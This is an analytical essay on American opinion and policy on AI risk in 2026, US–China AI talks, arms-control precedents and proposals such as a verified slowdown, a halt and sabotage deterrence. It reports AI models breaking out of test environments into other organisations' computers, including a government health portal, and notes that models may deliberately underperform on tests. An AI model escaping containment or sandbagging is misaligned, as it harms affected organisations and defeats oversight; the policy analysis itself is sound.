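Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, and they already thought so before this summer's incidents. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of adults chose "too quickly" in a survey on 17–23 February, while 19% chose "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". In October, after the Hugging Face incident and the companies' calls for a slowdown, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The two polls worded their answers differently, which could hide a small change, but they show no sign of a surge.

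General attitudes toward AI have become more negative. In a Bentley University and Gallup poll this year, nearly four in ten adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Only 27% trusted businesses to use it responsibly (Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*).

What people say they want done about AI depends a good deal on the question. Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 adults online in the four days to 20 September, as reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In that poll, 55% said slowing down AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing. Asked which mattered more, 73% chose developing AI "safely and responsibly" and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. But in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, people wanted to slow development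 without stopping it, and most also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. A government may have to choose between slowing its own companies and outpacing China.

Support for a pause looks strongest in a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, its survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025, found that 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73% wanted slow, heavily regulated development. The wording probably raised the 64% figure, since few people will say they want a technology before it is proven safe. Even so, half of the respondents expected companies to build expert-level AI with minimal safeguards (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

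Most of these people aren't motivated by fear of extinction. In a YouGov (2026) poll in late May, 22% of Americans agreed that everyone on Earth would die if anyone built superintelligence. In the October poll, about eight in ten thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. A politician could win most of these voters with a jobs programme and compulsory testing, without mentioning a treaty.

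### Opinions, votes and money

People who tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast won't necessarily change their vote over it, because that would mean giving up something else. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a district and 64% of them, or 192,000, think AI is moving too fast. If 1% of those would switch candidates over it, the issue is worth about 1,900 votes. An advertising campaign that swayed 1% of all voters, even without mentioning AI, would be worth 3,000.

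The AI industry has copied the election tactics of cryptocurrency companies, whose political fund spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections, mostly on advertisements about subjects other than cryptocurrency. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), started in August 2025 with backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, and raised $125 million that year. It opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Meta set up its own funds. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. The industry is divided, but the side that wants fewer rules has had more money to spend.

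Anger about data centres has changed what politicians do more clearly than any other part of this debate. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, cites polls in which at least 71% of people opposed a data centre in their area and 77% worried about electricity prices. In the first quarter of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved over the summer to pause or restrict it.

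These protests have probably slowed the industry more than any law on frontier AI, but they are an unreliable basis for a halt. A company can satisfy neighbours who want quiet and cheap electricity by paying for its own power station or building elsewhere, without making its models any safer.

### Support among politicians

Support for prohibiting the development of superintelligence has crossed party lines. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known scientists to have warned about AI, as well as Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral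 Mike Mullen, and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

The statement does not specify who would enforce the prohibition, how, or against whom. That helps explain how Rice and Bannon could both sign it, but it also leaves the hardest disagreements unresolved.

Since then Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who in 2025 backed a moratorium on state AI laws, has called the risk of extinction "scary as hell", and both Sanders and Bannon have asked for federal action. But in the October poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and only half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, and the president, who can veto whatever Congress passes, is a Republican. Few respondents thought either party handled AI better than the other, so neither has much of a reputation on the issue to defend.

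Republicans lost ground in the November elections. The Future of Life Institute responded to the Senate results with a statement titled *The pro-human movement is winning*, but people voted on many other issues, so a lost seat is weak evidence of their views on AI. No frontier AI bill had become law by early December. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when every unfinished bill lapses, including the Sanders-Casar ban and the FRONTIER Act. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, wanted Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence before then, writing that "it can’t wait until 2027" (VOA). Until January 2029, even a new Congress that agreed with her would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to enact such a law.

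Many people also doubt that the government could regulate AI well. Most respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. But *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) describes a Fox News poll in which 63% of voters were not confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly. States have more room to act. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to study new safety rules, including a compulsory kill switch, according to Scripps News.

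### A resignation and its audience

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Others had made the same complaint to much smaller audiences. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic last February drew about a million.

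Coxon's warnings are harder to dismiss as publicity because he left two months before he would have received any of his shares and, as he pointed out, had nothing more to gain from a higher valuation (Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026)). Senior colleagues also backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's alignment teams, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

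Lichtenberg doubts that a better argument made the difference. By September people were already angry about data centres, and a post that happens to spread early can start what economists call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. Cascades can spread true warnings as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence either way about whether he is right. But the audience did matter politically. Within about two days, a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence, and on 12 September Amodei published his plan for pacing, though employees had asked for something similar in July.

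### At the United Nations

The subject then dominated the opening of the UN General Assembly. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) lists the main events. On 21 September, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

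Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council on 23 September. Altman argued that even a 0.1% risk of catastrophe would be unacceptable, and Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. A treaty has outlawed those weapons since the 1970s, so a government would give up little by agreeing. Bengio told the council not to accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in the race, because it "is the product of choices".

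The UN is poorly equipped to change those choices. The Security Council can bind every member state, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. The General Assembly can only make recommendations. On 23 November, Secretary-General Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue the agreement.

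Smaller groups can move faster because they leave out whoever objects. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

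### Washington and Beijing

Trump's objection to restraint is that the United States is winning. After Xi's visit to Washington in late September, he told reporters that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", that it led by at least a year, and that China wanted to stop American progress (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Before the visit, he had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Xi sounded more cautious, saying that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

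China says it is willing to keep talking to the United States and that the UN should be central to a fair system of global AI governance. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, repeated this on 28 September, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2026). Trump's suspicion isn't absurd, since a country that is behind usually gains more from a slowdown than the leader does. In their statements, Xi and Guo do not offer to limit Chinese companies or to let foreign inspectors in. But the American government will not find out whether China would accept any limits if it refuses to discuss them.

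The two leaders agreed in September on a dialogue and an incident channel but left much undecided. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other about an incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold with the other and assign technical staff. He thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed by VOA, gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

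No US federal law requires such reports. OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government health portal in June, but Australia, a close US ally, heard about it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A hotline to Beijing would be of little use if Washington learned of incidents equally late.

The US-China dialogue on AI is part of the two countries' trade talks, where its first round took place in September (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). This gives it powerful leaders, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. It also means that AI safety is discussed alongside tariffs and chips. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and China threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump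 as China’s best option to contain chip row* predicts more tension before the trade truce expires in January.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen three days after the new chip rules. Xi asked for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The clearest result was the unwritten understanding that humans must be involved in military decisions made using AI. This covers more decisions than Xi's 2024 written agreement with President Biden to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. However, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the new understanding would work or be monitored.

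It is unclear whether the dialogue due in November took place. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Taiwan's United Daily News gave the date as 27 November. On 24 November, Abiri proposed in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the upcoming dialogue discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Neither government is known to have announced a result. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

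Trump's tone has softened since September. Early in November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). In Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good" but said "we have to watch it". He has not softened on the pace of development or on international regulation, so there is political room for testing and incident reports but not for a halt.

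### Four precedents

Advocates of a treaty often point out that rivals have reached difficult agreements before. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt, a Labour peer, cites a nuclear treaty from the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98% of countries have ratified. He is right that agreement is possible in bad times, but how much these precedents support an AI treaty depends on how closely the earlier problems resemble AI.

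| Case | Could others detect a breach? | Was there a substitute? | Who had to hold back? | Commercial value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | Only with inspectors inside the Soviet Union | No | Two governments | None for bombs, high hopes for nuclear power | The Soviet Union refused |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Usually, because making bomb fuel takes large plants | Protection by an ally, and civilian nuclear power | A few dozen capable countries | None for bombs | Nine countries have nuclear weapons |
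| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Yes, by sampling the air | Yes, other chemicals | A small number of producers | Moderate | Production of the worst chemicals has almost ended |
| Limits on human cloning | Poorly, because a small laboratory is enough | Fertility treatment | Every capable laboratory | Low | Many national bans and no confirmed cloned baby |
| A halt to frontier AI | Large clusters of chips, for now | AI tools, for some uses | The United States, China and a handful of companies at first | Very high | |

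The Baruch Plan is the closest historical parallel to relations between the United States and China. The United States offered to give up its atomic bombs, but only after an international authority controlled all dangerous nuclear work everywhere, with no veto over punishments. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. In its view, the plan would open its territory to inspectors and stop its research while the Americans still had the weapons and the knowledge to build them. It tested a bomb three years later. China could see an AI agreement the same way if American companies kept their lead and their chips, so the order of concessions matters as much as the final limit.

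The Non-Proliferation Treaty worked better than many people expected. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. The treaty's lesson about controlling supply applies to AI, because a few countries control the equipment for making advanced chips, much as a few controlled nuclear technology. But the treaty mainly stopped newcomers. The five countries it recognised as nuclear powers kept their weapons, and the global stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s. A halt to frontier AI would require those in the lead to stop, which is much harder.

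The Montreal Protocol restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, had opposed regulation but came to support it once it expected to sell replacements. Violations were also unusually easy to detect. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that someone was making a banned chemical again. Later research traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell. AI training runs can't be detected by sampling the air. Tool AI is the closest equivalent to a replacement product, but companies will accept it only if they expect to earn about as much from it as from agents.

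Human cloning shows that restraint can last even when violations are hard to detect, if there is little to gain and scientists disapprove. Neither condition holds for AI, in which companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars. Governments at the UN agreed that nobody should clone a baby, but they failed to write a treaty because they could not agree whether to ban cloning for medical research too. In 2005 they settled for a nonbinding declaration. Negotiators who agree to ban superintelligence could fail in the same way if they cannot agree how much ordinary AI research to ban with it.

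### Whether it takes a disaster

Many people on both sides of this debate believe governments will not act until AI kills a large number of people. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) argues against waiting for even another warning shot. Waiting for a real disaster would fail if humanity could not recover from the first one.

History only partly supports the pessimists' view that governments change course only after a disaster. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later without waiting for a visible rise in skin cancer. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended without a nuclear explosion over any city, and within a year the United States and the Soviet Union had a hotline and a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Disaster does not guarantee a change of course either. The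 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed despite the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

A shock can also speed up a race. The first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, alarmed Americans, and President Truman responded by ordering work on the hydrogen bomb. The effect of a shock depends largely on whom people blame. If a Chinese model caused the next serious incident, many Americans would conclude that their own companies should go faster. Bessent already argues that American developers must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

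The incidents of 2026 were a small test of all this. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. The companies tightened their monitoring, members of Congress wrote bills, six executives signed the White House Accord, and Washington and Beijing agreed on their incident channel. But Congress passed nothing, and the president still refused to slow down. Public opinion hardly moved either. The share of Americans who thought AI was bad for society rose from 36% to 39% between August and September, a change about the size of the poll's margin of error.

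Most of these responses addressed the poor containment that the incidents had exposed. Fixing containment is sensible and fairly cheap. Slowing development would cost companies and investors far more, and people who regard the incidents as ordinary carelessness see no reason to accept that cost. An incident that good monitoring could not have prevented would make a stronger case for a slowdown, even if it did less damage.

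Preparation also affects what a crisis leads to. American, British and Soviet diplomats had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958, so when the Cuban missile crisis gave their leaders a reason to reach an agreement, they had years of drafts to work from. MIRI and ControlAI have written their drafts in the hope of a similar moment, but governments have done much less to prepare.

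## How the strategies compare on feasibility

Advocates who want to be ready for the next crisis have to decide which strategy to prepare. They often argue about which is most "feasible", but the word covers four different questions:

- Can governments or companies adopt the strategy in time?
- Will the people it applies to obey it?
- Would it prevent a catastrophe if they did?
- What would it cost if its advocates have overstated the danger?

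A voluntary promise is easy to adopt but may prevent very little. A good inspection system makes a treaty easier to enforce, but it won't make an unwilling president sign one. Amodei calls a halt both infeasible and undesirable. These are separate objections, and a critic could refute one without refuting the other.

States have a mixed record of obeying limits on weapons and their use. CNAS (2022), an American think tank, reports that the ban on permanently blinding lasers has worked very well, but attempts to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities broke down in wartime. Armies lose little by giving up blinding lasers. Frontier AI is more like the bomber, because a government that gives up either may fear losing a war.

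Even agreements that states obey can end. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 after 15 years. The two countries now have no agreed limits for the first time in over 50 years (Messmer, 2026, *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*). An AI agreement that lasted 15 years would cover a ten-year slowdown, but not a halt of several decades.

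The harm from a false alarm depends on why it was false. If AI is powerful and easy to align, every year of delay means a year without better medicine. If AI progress is about to stall anyway, limits will rarely stop anything useful, and the main cost is checking compliance. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, expects these checks to be cheap. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report his estimate that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add at most 1% to the price of a new data centre.

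### MIRI's four courses

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI compares four courses that the world could take:

- **Off switch and halt:** countries build the means to stop AI development, then probably use them.
- **US national project:** the United States races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide.
- **Light touch:** governments leave most decisions to the companies, much as they did in April 2026.
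- **Threat of sabotage:** countries attack, or threaten to attack, any rival project that looks too dangerous.

MIRI judges each course by four dangers: people losing control of AI, criminals misusing it, great powers going to war, and an authoritarian government entrenching itself. It finds only the first course acceptable. It reaches this verdict by argument rather than measurement, and relies largely on its belief that AI built with present methods will probably escape human control. Someone who puts that risk at 5% would worry more about war and authoritarian rule, and MIRI concedes that a light touch may carry a slightly lower risk of both than a national project.

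This comparison mostly concerns whether each strategy would work if adopted. If a halt is politically impossible, MIRI suggests building the off switch first, because even people who oppose a halt should want to be able to stop a catastrophic technology. MIRI calls this idea uncontroversial, which is too optimistic. An off switch requires foreign inspectors and shared control of chips, and Trump has rejected even milder forms of international regulation.

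### Plans graded by political will

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, compares five plans, each suited to a different level of political will. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and gives researchers about ten years for safety work. In Plan B the US government secures a lead of one to three years, and in Plan C the leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. Plan D relies on a small team with limited compute inside a company, and in Plan E hardly anyone tries to reduce the risk. Greenblatt's estimated risk of an AI takeover rises from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E.

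Greenblatt nevertheless concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, which depend mainly on company staff and leaders. This is reasonable if governments are unlikely to act. But political will depends partly on what people campaign for, so anyone who treats it as fixed may underrate attempts to change it.

Greenblatt later helped write a much more ambitious proposal, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Both countries declare their chips and pause training while they install monitoring equipment. They then resume AI research in public, under a capability limit that they raise jointly. Around 2035 they stop at AI as good as the best human experts and spend several years using it to work on alignment.

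Eli Lifland, another of the six authors, estimated how this plan and its alternatives would turn out if the United States attempted them from early 2029. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports the figures. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates of how likely each plan is to actually happen.

| Plan | Time from AI that automates coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance that the plan happens |
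|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's projects and spend the lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: American regulation without sabotage | 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race at almost full speed | 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

It is unclear from these figures whether Plan A, the most ambitious plan, deserves more effort than American regulation. Plan A improves the chance of avoiding a takeover by 47 percentage points compared with the race in Plan D. Multiplying that by its 3–15% chance of happening gives an expected gain of 1.4 to 7 points. American regulation improves the chance by only 20 points but is more likely to happen, so its expected gain is 1.6 to 5 points.

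The authors also disagree with each other. If a company uses only a few months of its lead to work on safety, Kokotajlo puts the chance of a misaligned takeover at about 70% and Greenblatt at about 20%. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), points out that the group has forecast AI progress well, and that Greenblatt came second among 413 entries in a forecasting contest for 2025. That record is a good reason to take their technical forecasts seriously, but it is much weaker evidence on whether China would sign a treaty.

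### Slowing down or stopping

The AI Futures Project also describes an indefinite halt, Plan S, which Lifland did not score. In a discussion of the project's *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo said Plan S "might even be better" than Plan A. The case for Plan S is that it is simpler, because regulators who forbid all new training do not have to judge repeatedly whether the next model is safe, as they would under Plan A.

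The group mainly worries that a halt would collapse within about a decade, before researchers limited to today's models had made enough progress on alignment. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, adds in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

Hidden chips are also a greater threat to a halt than to a slowdown, because a secret project could advance while all others were stopped. Under Plan A, much larger public projects would stay ahead of any secret one. Alexander reports an estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of chips. In the scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 280 million H100s by 2029, so the remaining 1.5% would be equivalent to 4.2 million. These could complete more than 140 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP in about 100 days.

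Plan A is meant to slow improvements in training methods, but it would also publish them, which could help secret projects. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted governments to restrict the sharing of research instead. Kokotajlo replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

### A national lead

Two rival strategies do not depend on an agreement to slow down. In the first, a country tries to stay far enough ahead to build superintelligence on its own terms. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks a frightened government might use its existing powers to take over the AI companies.

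The case for a national lead is strongest if rivals will never keep an agreement. One government can order its companies to improve security, share safety research and use part of their lead to work on alignment. It doesn't need other countries to agree, and it may be able to act within months.

The main objection is that a lead helps only if alignment takes less time than the lead lasts. A government also has to know how long its lead is, which MIRI points out is difficult when models may deliberately do badly on tests. Rivals would also react to the lead. Rendall and colleagues worry that AI might find the missile submarines or mobile launchers that a country relies on to retaliate against a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome every countermeasure. Even if he is right, a government that feared losing these weapons could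 be quicker to use them in a crisis, or could let AI help decide when to launch them.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the same rivalry but expect it to restrain everyone. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that races for superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it succeeds or loses control, so its rivals have a reason to stop it. They argue that no government will race if each expects its own project to be met with cyberattacks or worse.

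Threatening to attack dangerous AI projects requires little trust, and governments already have many of the necessary weapons. But they must notice a project early enough to stop it, since a late attack could be useless. Bombing a data centre could also start a war. MIRI warns that even if no country seeks dominance, companies may keep improving AI for commercial reasons until they lose control of it, without ever crossing a line that would provoke an attack.

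Agreements could reduce these problems by defining the forbidden projects and letting each side monitor the other. Deterrence would then resemble a treaty enforced by violence. AI 2040, as Hamamoto describes it, offers a milder version. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily reach them. A country that broke the agreement would lose its chips, without anyone having to be killed. It is hard to imagine either government putting some of its most valuable property within such easy reach of its rival.

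### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows how the first three questions interact. Suppose a strategy succeeds only if governments adopt it, people obey it and it then prevents a catastrophe. These percentages are invented:

| Strategy | Adopted in time | Obeyed, if adopted | Works, if obeyed | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | 5% | 70% | 90% | 3.2% |
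| National regulation | 40% | 60% | 20% | 4.8% |
| National regulation, if alignment is hard | 40% | 60% | 5% | 1.2% |

Regulation comes out ahead at first, although it is much less likely to work. If alignment is hard, testing and short delays will rarely be enough, and regulation falls behind. The two strategies are equal when regulation has about a 13% chance of working. People who agree about politics can therefore prefer different strategies because they disagree about alignment.

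If there is too little time for a treaty, people who think alignment is only moderately hard will find a national lead more attractive. Those who think nobody can align superintelligence with present methods will reject a national lead however little time remains, because even the winner would lose control.

The calculation leaves out, among other things, the fact that its three steps are related. Governments frightened enough to adopt a halt would probably try hard to enforce it, so an estimate of the 70% based on today's governments would make the halt look less feasible than it is.

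It also ignores partial success. A halt that collapsed after three years would count as a failure, even though the alignment research done in that time might prevent a catastrophe later. A failed strategy can also do harm. If only the most careful companies obeyed a halt, the least careful would take the lead.

Splitting a plan into more steps can make it look unlikely to succeed. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists eight conditions on which Google's 2025 safety plan depends. If each were 90% likely and independent of the others, there would be a 43% chance that all eight hold. Having alternatives within a step raises the odds. A step that can succeed in either of two independent ways, each 50% likely, has a 75% chance of success.

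Finally, a campaigner needs to know how much each figure would change with extra effort. Raising the chance of adopting a halt from 5% to 6% adds about 0.6 percentage points to its overall chance of success. Raising the chance of adopting regulation from 40% to 45% adds the same amount. A strategy with a low overall chance of success can still be the best use of an extra hour of work if few people are working on it.

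### The strategies side by side

The next table replaces invented percentages with rough judgements about the situation in December 2026, and gives the main ground for each.

| Strategy | Adopted in time? | Obeyed? | Effective if obeyed? | Cost if the danger is overstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies pace themselves together | Partly: some have paused or admitted evaluators, but none has accepted a common limit | Doubtful: there are no penalties, and investors want growth | Moderate if an extra year or two is enough for alignment | Fairly low: products arrive later, and companies can soon resume |
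| National testing and powers to stop | Possible: both parties have sponsored bills, but Congress has passed none | Likely at home if inspectors are competent | Moderate: foreign developers can continue | Moderate: delays, and an advantage for companies with many lawyers |
| Verified slowdown with China | Unlikely: the two governments have agreed only to talk | Uncertain, but public projects should outpace secret ones | Fairly high in its authors' view | Moderate: AI keeps improving under intrusive inspection |
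| International halt | Very unlikely without a shock | Uncertain: inspectors can find large clusters more easily than small ones | High while it lasts | Very high: people lose better general AI, perhaps for decades |
| Tool AI through liability and licences | Possible: it needs new laws but no treaty at first | Mixed: customers can easily turn some tools into agents | Moderate, but weak against militaries | Moderate: people lose convenient agents |
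| Scientist AI | Uncertain: it has money but no full system | Depends on companies choosing to use it | Unknown: the theory is ahead of the experiments | Low: the research is useful anyway |
| Defensive technology | Already under way | Needs little obedience, but many organisations install updates slowly | Good against many human attacks, unproven against superintelligence | Low: clean air and secure software are useful anyway |
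| National lead | Likely: it fits present US policy | Likely at home, but rivals will resist | Low if alignment takes longer than the lead lasts | High: an arms race and concentrated power |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Partly: governments can already attack computers | Uncertain: a rival may hide its project or doubt the threat | Moderate against a bid for dominance, weak against gradual commercial progress | High: a harmless project could start a war |

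No strategy does well on every criterion. The easiest to adopt offer the least protection against an uncontrolled superintelligence, while the halt offers the most and is the hardest to adopt. Someone unsure about the danger might therefore sensibly start with measures that would be useful even if it turned out to be small, but these will not be enough if alignment is as hard as MIRI believes.

### Whether the strategies help one another

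Advocates can pursue more than one strategy. The evaluators Anthropic has admitted are learning to check a company's claims, and a treaty would need people with that experience. A national register of chips could later become part of an international one. Defensive technology and good tools would make a long halt easier to bear.

Some advocates now plan to proceed in stages. *Total research transparency would be nice*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Plan A as a crude emergency deal that governments gradually turn into a mature system. Kokotajlo now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. According to Rodriguez and Cox, he argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they build on American progress. This argument is more convincing while Chinese companies are well behind, because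 once they reach the frontier, they will have less to copy and more reason to keep going.

In August the AI Futures Project suggested several rules for that first stage. As Hamamoto reports, one would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier, a much longer wait than Amodei's 60 to 90 days. Another would reserve perhaps 70% of a company's compute for customers and 25% for transparent safety work. If both shares applied, only 5% would remain for making AI more capable.

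Other combinations of strategies conflict. Releasing powerful open models for defence spreads the technology that a treaty would have to control. A government that sabotages China's projects will find it harder to persuade China to accept inspectors. Plan A calls for publishing research that MIRI's agreement would prohibit, so governments could not simply adopt one and add the other later.

A weak measure can also use up the political will that a stronger one needs. Suppose alignment is hard, so that regulation adds only 1.2 percentage points to the chance of success in the earlier calculation. If its inspectors and registers raise the chance of adopting a halt from 5% to 8%, the chance of success rises by almost 2 more points. If voters instead conclude that the government has solved the problem, and the chance of a halt falls to 2%, the chance of success drops by almost 2 points, which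 outweighs the 1.2 points that regulation added.

In nuclear history, some limited measures were slow to lead to stronger ones, while others made stronger ones easier to adopt. The 1963 test ban ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere and calmed public fear of radioactive fallout, but the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests afterwards, underground. Governments did not agree on the text of a complete ban until 1996, and it has still not entered into force. International nuclear inspectors at first checked mainly the materials that countries declared. After they discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, governments could give stronger powers to an organisation that already had trained staff and access to nuclear sites.
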